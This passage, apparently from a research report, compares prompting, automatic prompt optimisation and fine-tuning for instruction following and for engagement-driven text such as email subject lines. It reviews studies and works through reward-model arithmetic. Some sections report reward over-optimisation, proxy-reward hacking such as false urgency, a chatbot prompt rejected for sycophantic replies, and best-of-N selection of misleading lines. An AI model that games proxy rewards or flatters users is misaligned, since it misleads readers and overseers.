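URIAL did less well when other researchers tested it. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which each model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows five of the nine models the researchers compared.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
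|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's average score over both answers was lower than the fine-tuned version's for all nine models. On first answers alone, URIAL scored higher only for the top two models in the table, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-answer score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by 1.6 with Meta's fine-tuning. The close results of 2023 may therefore be due as much to weak fine-tuning as to strong prompting.

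Some of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the software always took the most probable token, and added a penalty for repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. At a higher temperature, the base model did much worse, while the fine-tuned model's score barely changed. Fine-tuning seems to have made poor continuations so improbable that the sampling method had little effect on the score.

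Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of URIAL's examples matter. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full examples gave a first-answer score of 6.95, and the three answers without their questions gave 6.83. The questions without answers gave 4.48, which is worse than the 6.25 for no examples. Pairing each question with an answer from a different kind of task lowered the score to 3.73. The content of the examples therefore mattered much more here than in the Upworthy test, where labeling the wrong headlines as winners changed GPT-4's results very little. A possible reason is that an answer shows its style in every line, whereas a winning headline is marked only by a one-word label, which may be wrong.

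### More examples, and training on the same ones

Zhao and colleagues added examples to the prompt from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully written questions and answers. First-answer scores rose until the prompt held about 20 to 30 examples and then levelled off. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell slightly beyond 100. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding more of them. When the researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples brought it to 7.81, still below the 8.27 of Meta's fine-tuned version.

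They then fine-tuned the same base models on the same examples. With Mistral-7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning were almost equal on first answers up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. So when data is scarce, prompting with examples can work as well as fine-tuning on them, or better.

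This didn't hold for follow-up questions. SkillMix contains only single exchanges, and adding more of them to the prompt made the models' second-turn answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same exchanges improved the second turn. Extending URIAL's three examples to two exchanges each raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, so the choice of examples was part of the problem, but the fine-tuned version still scored higher, at 7.73. For a chatbot developer who cares about long conversations, this weakness matters more than a small loss on first answers.

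### Imitating the fine-tuned model's answers

Two models can get the same benchmark score and still write different answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the wording of answers in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. To measure the overlap between two answers, they reduced the words to their stems, then divided the number of distinct stems the answers share by the number that appear in either.

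A prompted base model can produce answers that overlap with Llama 2 Chat's about as much as the chat model's own answers overlap with each other. Two answers from the chat model to the same open-ended question had an average overlap of 0.34. With the best prompt, the closest of five answers from the base model had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer. On a second set of questions, about controversial topics, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

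However, the best prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. This is a fair test of whether the base model can write such an answer, which was the aim, but it can't replace fine-tuning because it requires the fine-tuned model's answer first. The comparison also took the closest of five answers, so some were less similar. The experiments covered only models with about 7 billion parameters.

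Lake and colleagues also found that the base model's answers varied much more than the chat model's. The average overlap between the base model's answers was 0.11 without examples and 0.24 with URIAL. The chat model's answers were longer and often combined points that the base model made in separate attempts. On controversial questions, the chat model tended to present both sides, while the base model usually took one. The difference in variety may matter for best-of-N sampling, which can only help if the candidates differ. A model whose answers are all similar may gain less from it, even if those answers are better on average.

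### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Agarwal and colleagues studied this approach, called many-shot in-context learning, in 2024. Many examples helped on tasks such as summarisation and translation, although *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that they found using the most examples did not always give the best results.

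*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested five classification tasks, including one that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, such as a lost or stolen card. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted to long inputs. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and on some tasks it was still improving at 2,000. Picking relevant examples also mattered less as their number grew. On the banking task, picking similar messages raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

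Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving much earlier on a task with about 150 categories. Some of their initial gain came from learning the names of the categories, since they gave fewer answers that weren't on the list.

Bertsch and colleagues think extra examples help mainly because the model can look up ones similar to the question, rather than because it works out a general rule from all of them. Their evidence is that accuracy hardly changed when they stopped most of the examples from attending to each other and let only the final question attend to everything.

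Looking up an example works well when the example contains the right answer. A message about a stolen card will have the same category as the last message about a stolen card. Click results are less reliable. Suppose one type of subject line beats another in 70% of tests. Someone who predicts the next test by copying the result of one earlier test will be right with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

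Someone who averages many earlier tests will learn which type is usually better and be right 70% of the time. So if a model relies on only the few most similar examples, hundreds of click results in a prompt may help it much less than the same number of correctly sorted bank messages.

Results on tabular data, where a model predicts a category from a row of values, are consistent with this. According to *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved accuracy by only about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini and about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which got worse after 64. A model with additional pretraining for many-example prompts improved by more than 15%. Ordinary models therefore struggle with large numbers of examples at least partly because of how developers train them, and future models may do better.

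In other tests, gains stopped or reversed. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900. Three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning continued to improve with more data. *LEAPS* (2026), which covers 30 models and inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, found that models became worse at learning patterns from their input as it got longer. Fine-tuned models often did worse than their base models, possibly because developers now concentrate on training them to reason.

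Even well-chosen examples can hurt performance if they are long. In some of the experiments in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved for each problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples came from harder problems and were much longer, and they distracted the model from the question. Ten similar pairs of headlines helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Upworthy, but each pair is only a few dozen tokens long.

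### Which method generalises better?

Researchers disagree about whether prompting or fine-tuning handles new kinds of cases better. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) points out that many early comparisons were unfair because they tested a large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. For example, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was prompted and compared with a fine-tuned model of 350 million.

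Mosbach and colleagues compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, using the same 16 examples and the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the test pairs were designed to fool a model that relies on shared words. For example, "the doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "the actor paid the doctor". The two methods did about equally well on ordinary pairs. On the misleading ones, fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better, and a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters matched a prompted one with 30 billion. But results varied a lot from run to run, and the smaller fine-tuned models did well only when the researchers used the misleading pairs to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

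*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, testing 18 models on artificial languages that none of them could have seen before. Each language is a set of strings generated by a fixed grammar. After learning from sample strings, each model was scored on how often it assigned a higher probability to a random new valid string than to a random string with one error, so 0.5 is chance. With 512 examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompted models, with up to 32 examples, averaged between 0.59 and 0.78 depending on the model family, and they did worst when the strings used tokens that had been rare in pretraining. When the researchers changed the grammar after the learning stage, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked only for the smallest change.

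Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found cases where prompting was clearly better than fine-tuning. They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning or by putting the facts in the prompt. In one dataset, the sentences about some fictional celebrities always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while sentences about others used both orders. The test gave the description of a celebrity from the first group and asked for the name. With the facts in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had come second in other training sentences. Prompting also did much better when the answer required combining two facts.

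*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training changes the weights in whatever way helps with the training task. Learning to answer "Who did Plato teach?" from the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" doesn't prepare a model to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if it could easily do so with the sentence in its prompt. A prompt keeps the whole sentence available, so the model can use it for purposes that nobody anticipated. In the paper's experiments, retrieving the original text and putting it in the prompt overcame many of these failures.

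With more preparation, fine-tuning can also enable a model to reverse facts and draw other inferences from them. Lampinen and colleagues asked the model to write out such inferences from the training facts, then added them to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched prompting in some tests and beat it in others. The main experiments used a single model and mostly nonsense words, but other researchers have seen several models struggle with reversed facts.

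These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests require different skills. Fine-tuning was better on the artificial languages, where a model has to find a pattern across hundreds of examples and apply it to similar ones. Prompting was better on the invented facts, where a model has to use one specific piece of information in a new way. Predicting which headline an audience will click is closer to the artificial-language task. Predicting what someone might read next from their last ten clicks is closer to the invented-facts task, and on the Microsoft News data, a prompted model did as well as a fine-tuned one.

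### Where the example answers came from

URIAL's success depended on knowing what a good answer looks like. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on ChatGPT and similar assistants, which they noticed often reply with lists, presumably because human raters had rewarded this during training. Lake and colleagues took their best examples directly from the fine-tuned model they wanted to imitate. In both cases, the examples used a style that had already been developed through preference training.

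Nextdoor had no such model to copy, because nobody had yet trained a writer on what its users opened.

Even matching a general-purpose assistant would not have been enough to improve engagement. ChatGPT's subject lines drew less engagement than the opening words of neighbours' posts, so a base model prompted to write like ChatGPT would presumably have done worse too, regardless of how GPT-4 or a paid annotator scored its output.

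The hypothesis is more encouraging. If a base model can already write most of what a fine-tuned model writes, it can probably also write subject lines that would get people to open an email, at least some of the time. The difficulty would then be getting it to write those lines reliably or recognising them among the others. A company that had fine-tuned one model on clicks might even be able to draw three good examples from its output and use them to prompt another model, but none of these experiments tried that.

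## Can a prompt be improved with measured results instead of training?

So far, the prompted models have mostly been given past results as examples of earlier winners. A company can also use results without fine-tuning by trying many prompts and keeping the one whose texts do best, or by showing the model its own earlier texts with their scores and asking for better ones. If either method works for engagement, a model can pursue an objective it was never trained on, and the case for fine-tuning is weaker.

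The first method treats the prompt as the thing to optimise. If $p$ is the prompt and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, the goal is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid p,\, x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Improving a prompt with measured results has the same objective as fine-tuning, but it searches over prompt wordings instead of model weights. Nextdoor's team did a small version of this by hand when it A/B tested several email prompts. The method avoids the problem with imitating winners because it selects prompts by their scores, not by their resemblance to past successes. But the model stays fixed, so the results can't be better than those from the best possible prompt.

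### Automatic prompt optimisation

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, an early method in which a language model writes the prompts. The model receives a description of the task, a few sample problems, and the prompts tried so far with their scores. It proposes new prompts, software scores them on problems with known answers, and the next request includes the results. This takes a lot of scoring. In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested the method on smaller models, each search ran for 100 rounds, and each round used about 260 school maths problems, or 3.5% of the training set.

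OPRO's optimizer learns how well a prompt did but not what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added that information. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the original prompt in a pool and score it on a fixed set of validation problems.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that have the best score on many individual problems.
3. Run it on a few training problems. Record the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program.
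4. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same training problems. If it does better, score it on the validation problems and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

When the researchers replaced the rule in step 2 with always revising the prompt that had the best average, the search tended to get stuck, and the gain over four tasks was 6 points instead of 12.

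One task was to answer questions that require two documents. The original prompt contained only an instruction to write a search query for the second document. GEPA's final prompt adds that the query should look for whatever the first document left out. For example, if the question is about a region's population and the first document covers one parish, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The table shows test scores for Qwen3-8B. GRPO always used 24,000 rollouts, which are scored attempts at a problem.

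| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing two documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
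| Other maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks with less than a third of the rollouts. Reinforcement learning did better only on competition maths, where the test has just 30 problems. Prompts also transfer between models. The ones GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for the ones it wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini.

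However, GRPO barely improved on the original prompt in the first task and did slightly worse in the second, so it wasn't a very strong competitor. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their results are good evidence that prompt search learns more from a few thousand rollouts, but they don't show which method would do better with far more.

Later work has tried to make the search more efficient or more effective. *ROMA* (2026) describes GEPA+, a variant of GEPA that needed 150 scorings instead of 560 and did better on three benchmarks. *RLPE* (2026) still requires training, but it uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts rather than the model that answers them.

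The search strategy may matter less than these refinements suggest. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several strategies for improving prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1. The simplest gave a language model the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, asked for variations, and kept one only if it scored higher. The most elaborate, SAGE, used a team of AI agents that wrote code to analyse the errors. On a task about financial formulas, the simple strategy reached 85.5% and SAGE 86.5%, up from 67.5% with no optimisation. On labelling financial terms, the simple strategy reached 77.5% and SAGE 76.5%.

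Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying many prompts and discarding those that score badly. This requires a score that is reliable and easy to obtain, which clicks are not.

### Scores in the prompt

In the second method, in-context reinforcement learning, the model learns from a record of its own attempts. Software adds each attempt and its reward to the prompt, and the model tries again. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Is Enough* that responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model supplied the rewards. They conclude that language models can optimise a numerical reward without changes to their weights.

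To use measured results to increase engagement, a model would have to try options whose value is still uncertain, then favour the ones that did well. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple game. The model chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the game and listed the results of all earlier rounds.

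A player who always picks the button with the best record so far may never return to the best button if it fails on its first press. GPT-4 often had this problem. In more than 60% of the 500-round games with the simplest prompt, it stopped choosing the best button early on and never came back to it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many other prompts with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and only one combination explored well. It used GPT-4, a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout. Software calculated the averages. With this combination, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half of the game in 3% of runs. That rose to 12% when the researchers replaced the summary with the raw list of results.

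Choosing email subject lines would be harder. The difference between 60% and 40% is enormous for click rates, and a summary of averages helps only if each option has been tried many times, whereas most subject lines are new. Subject lines are also never neutral labels, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the names of the options bias how models explore.

These were 2023 models. According to the review of later work in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models that reason before answering explore more like people in simple games but still have trouble in complex ones. Building a standard exploration algorithm into the system can work much better than relying on a prompt to make the model explore. LOLA, by Ye and colleagues, similarly leaves exploration to an algorithm.

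Even when answers improve, the rewards may not be the reason. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave models their own earlier attempts at programming problems and a simulated science course. Performance improved, as it had for Song and colleagues. They then reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts looked best, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. The improvement was nearly the same in each case.

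In a stricter test, each condition used the same five earlier attempts and differed only in the scores attached to them. The researchers examined 360 combinations of a programming problem and a model. In 213 of them, the earlier attempts with their true scores didn't help. In 133, they helped, but reversed or random scores did at least as well. True scores gave the best results in only 14. (Ties counted against the true scores, so this probably understates their effect somewhat.)

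Kwon and colleagues also measured how often a model reproduced programs it had been shown. Qwen3.5-9B's programs matched one of ten stored attempts 16.3% of the time when the prompt included none of them, and 34.3% of the time when it included all ten without scores. Adding the true scores shifted the copying only slightly toward better attempts. The model produced the worst attempt 0.7% of the time with no attempts in the prompt, and 2.5% of the time when the prompt showed that attempt with its low score. Telling the model to try something different made almost no difference. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising its share from 3.0% to 13.2%.

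This is discouraging for subject-line prompts, because adding the losing lines for contrast may lead the model to write more lines like them.

The experiments didn't include the largest models, and they mostly tested raw lists of attempts. Results seem more useful when something processes them first. In the button game, software calculated the averages. In GEPA, a language model turns failures into written rules, which software then tests.

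### When people supply the score

In most of these benchmarks, a program can score an answer as soon as the model has written it. A click rate takes an experiment. If $p$ is now the click rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

views. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) derives this rule, which Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, also recommends. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. At a click rate of 1.5%, a relative improvement of 10% is a difference of 0.0015, so

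$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.015 \times 0.985}{0.0015^2} \approx 105{,}000$$

This is about three times the 37,000 views calculated earlier, because the better version must now win by a statistically significant margin, not just come out ahead. Detecting an improvement one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many views.

| Rate before the change | Views per version, 10% improvement | Views per version, 1% improvement |
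|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 105,000 | 10.5 million |
| 5% | 30,400 | 3.0 million |
| 20% | 6,400 | 640,000 |

The last column is the relevant one for many established products. The deployed ad-writing system in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) raised click-through rates by 1.11% over text written by people. *Interactor* (2026) reports a 0.74% gain in ad revenue from a test with more than 60 million ad views.

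GEPA's longest searches used around 7,000 rollouts. At a click rate of 1.5%, 7,000 email views would produce about 105 clicks, spread across all the candidate prompts. GEPA's optimizer can also use an error message to identify why a program failed, but a click or an unopened email comes with no explanation, so any reason the optimizer proposes is a guess.

A prompt can be tested on more users than an individual text can, because the clicks on all the texts it generates can be combined. Nextdoor had only a few hundred recipients for each subject line, but it could use the same prompt for thousands of posts. A large company can therefore test a handful of prompts on real users, though probably not hundreds.

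### A chatbot prompt optimised for return visits

Published cases of automatic prompt optimisation against live user engagement are rare. Zhu and colleagues describe one at Slingshot AI, which used SAGE to improve the prompt of its mental-health chatbot, Ash. The company wanted to raise next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day.

In each cycle, SAGE's agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinicians reviewed them, and one to three went into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The prompt with the largest gain became the new standard, unless it made the chatbot less safe or more sycophantic. The company ran eight cycles and changed the prompt in seven.

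Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. But this is too high, because picking the best of several noisy results tends to favour prompts that were lucky. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking each measured gain $d$ towards the average gain of all the candidates, $\mu$:

$$\hat{d} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(d - \mu)$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the true gains vary between prompts, and $s$ is the standard error of the measurement. A noisier test moves the estimate closer to the average. In the last cycle, the measured gain was 6.5% with a standard error of 3.1%. With $\mu = 1.0\%$ and $\tau = 1.9\%$, the corrected gain is about 2.5%. The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

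Only two of the eight cycles produced a convincing result on their own. The company also didn't keep a group of users on the original prompt, so the total depends on the assumption that gains measured over two days last and can be multiplied together. Retention across the whole product rose 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a company can raise engagement by changing only a prompt. Some of the new instructions stopped Ash from looking for hidden emotions in practical complaints. If a user complains that their dog keeps wetting the floor, for example, Ash should talk about the dog and not about the user's fear of losing control. A prompt can fix this kind of problem because any current model can follow such an instruction. The conversations and retention data were useful for discovering that the instruction was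 needed.

The retention data alone would not have been a safe guide. In the fourth cycle, the company rejected a prompt that asked for shorter replies. Its retention result was acceptable, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the existing prompt.

Zhu and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the same conversations, so we can't tell whether training would have achieved more.

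### Using a reward model to score prompts

Few companies can run an A/B test for every candidate. In advertising, writing new candidates now takes little effort, and testing them is the bottleneck, according to *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025). Its method has a language model compare several possible edits and sends only the most promising result for evaluation. It beat GEPA in eight advertising scenarios with the same number of evaluations, but the evaluators were simulated consumers. Personas predicted Upworthy's readers poorly, so the ranking of the two methods might be different with real people.

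The scores can also come from a reward model. For each candidate prompt, the system would write texts for a few hundred stored posts, score them with the reward model and take the average. It could compare hundreds of prompts without showing anything to users, then run an A/B test on the best few.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system at Meta that searches for individual texts instead of a reusable prompt. The team fine-tuned a small Llama model on past A/B tests to rank marketing messages. A second language model, which the team didn't fine-tune, writes five variations of a message written by a person. The ranker orders them, and the second model reads the ordered list, describes what the better ones have in common, and writes five more. The ranker then scores all ten.

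In the main experiment, Meta tested 50 messages on 5.1 million email recipients, 40 produced this way and 10 written by people. The best AI message had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and AI wrote all of the top six. In two smaller experiments, the best AI message beat the best human one by 46.7% and 36.2%.

These gains are far larger than Nextdoor's, but they come from comparing the best of 40 AI messages with the best of 10 human ones. At least half of the AI messages did no better than the average human message, so deploying one without testing it would have been risky. The experiment also included no AI messages written without the ranker, so it is hard to say how much the ranker contributed.

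The ranker could not replace the live test. The message it ranked first came 43rd out of 50 in the test, and the message that won was 19th in its ranking. But its top 30 included five of the six messages that beat the best human-written one, so it was useful for deciding what to test.

Repeated optimisation against the ranker also quickly stopped helping. Lee and colleagues scored the messages with a second ranker, trained on different experiments. One round of revision raised this independent score by 0.36, equivalent to the revised messages beating the first drafts just under 60% of the time. The gain was 0.22 after two rounds and 0.16 after three. This looks like reward over-optimisation, even though the generator's weights hadn't changed.

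Mistakes may at least be easier to see in a prompt than in a fine-tuned model. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines prompts that GEPA has optimised for proxy rewards. If false urgency gets a high score during the search, the final prompt may include a plain English instruction to use it, whereas a fine-tuned model would have the same habit somewhere in its weights.

A reward model still needs preference data, however. Meta's ranker learned from records of which message did better in past experiments, and a company could use the same records to fine-tune the generator. Lee and colleagues caution that smaller advertisers may not have enough of these records.

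## How does preference data change what a model writes?

An A/B test shows which of two texts did better, but it doesn't change how the model writes the next one. Fine-tuning on the winners, best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all make some texts more likely to reach readers and others less likely. A small example shows how these four methods differ.

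Suppose a neighbour posts about a dog found in the street, and the generator can write only three subject lines.

| Subject line | Original probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Hi neighbors" | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: "Dog found" | 0.3 | 1 |
| C: "Brown dog found on Elm Street" | 0.2 | 2 |

A higher reward means that readers respond better. The generator writes the worst line most often, and its average reward is 0.7.

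### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is to keep the winning text $y_c$ from each test and apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as if each winner were a model answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

This loss is lowest when the model writes each line as often as it appears among the winners. Suppose the developer draws two lines from the generator for each of many tests, and the better line always wins. Two copies of the same line count as a win for that line. A wins only if both draws are A, which happens 25% of the time. C wins if at least one draw is C, so its share is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, and B gets the other 39%. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would have an average reward of 1.11.

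Real readers are less consistent. If B beats A in 73% of tests, C beats B in 73%, and C beats A in 88%, then the winners are 35% A, 34% B and 30% C. A is the worst line but still the most common winner because the generator wrote it so often. Discarding the tests between identical lines would cut A's share to 17%, but the shares would still depend on how often the generator writes each line.

The SFT loss contains only the chosen text $y_c$, so training doesn't use the rejected texts or the margin by which the chosen text won. At Nextdoor, a line with 11% more clicks than its alternative and a line with three times as many would each have added one example of equal weight.

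The winning lines may also come mostly from one source, as they did at Nextdoor. If a rule's line wins 60% of the tests, a model that can't predict from the post which source will win minimizes this loss by giving the rule's line a probability of 0.6. Software that always picks the most probable text would then output the rule's line every time.

Supervised fine-tuning works better when each training output was preferred over many alternatives. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 2 used a reward model to pick the best of several outputs, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the selected outputs.

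### Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model learns from both texts in a pair. Its training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

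where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 1 gives the better line a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. These are the chances used above for the less consistent readers.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\phi$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

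where $y_r$ is the rejected text. If the model scores the chosen line 2 points above the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores it 2 points below, the pair adds 2.13.

Each label records only which line won, but repeated tests show how large the difference is. If line C beats line A more consistently than it beats line B, the reward model's training loss is lowest when A has a lower score than B. A company rarely repeats the same test many times, so in practice the reward model has to learn the size of the difference from similar lines on different posts.

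With click data, these scores also depend on how many people took part in each test. In the earlier example of two headlines with click rates of 1.5% and 1.65%, going from 3,500 to 37,000 views per headline raised the better one's chance of winning from 69% to 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference between the same two headlines is 0.8 in the smaller tests and 2.9 in the larger ones. A reward difference therefore doesn't measure the difference in clicks, and a company that mixes small and large tests should allow for this.

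### Choosing among candidates

Best-of-N sampling shows readers the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a text from the generator scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, Beirami and colleagues show that the system displays $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

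For line B, $F$ is 0.8 and $F^-$ is 0.5. With two candidates and a perfect judge, the system shows B with probability $0.8^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.39$, A with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.36. Perfectly consistent readers would pick winners in the same proportions, so SFT on those winners trains the generator to imitate best-of-2. With five candidates, the probabilities are 0.03 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.67 for C.

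The generator still writes C only 20% of the time, but readers see it 67% of the time because the reward model selects which line to show. A reward model can therefore raise engagement without any change to the generator, which only has to write a good line occasionally. The information about the audience is in the reward model.

If the generator never writes a good line, the reward model can only choose the least bad one. When the generator writes C 20% of the time, best-of-5 includes C at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. If it wrote C once in a thousand attempts, that probability would fall to 0.5%, and reaching 67% would take about 1,100 candidates. A developer can also add candidates from other prompts, other models or, as at Nextdoor, people.

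Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more general limit. They measure how well a generator covers the texts of a better policy $\pi^*$ with

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator. Higher values mean worse coverage. For a policy that always writes C, the value is $1/0.2 = 5$, and it would be 1,000 if the generator wrote C once in a thousand attempts. For any way of using the reward model's scores, and any $\mathcal{C}$ of at least 16 that the generator allows, there are cases in which the result falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

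$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{\mathcal{C}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on text from the original generator. A line that the generator almost never writes hardly affects this average, so the reward model can be badly wrong about such a line and still have a low measured error.

This is also why more candidates can make the results worse. Suppose one line in a hundred is misleading, such as "Free puppy", which readers dislike but the reward model scores highest. Best-of-5 would pick such a line about 5% of the time, and best-of-100 about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues observed a similar pattern on school maths problems. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

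### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Best-of-N generates and scores $N$ texts for every prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to write high-scoring text on the first attempt.

If training only maximised the average reward, the best policy would write the highest-scoring text every time, which here is C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Collapse might be acceptable for a single subject line if C really were the best one. They acknowledge a similar argument for translation and summarisation. But with an imperfect reward model, the generator may collapse onto "Free puppy".

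Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model:

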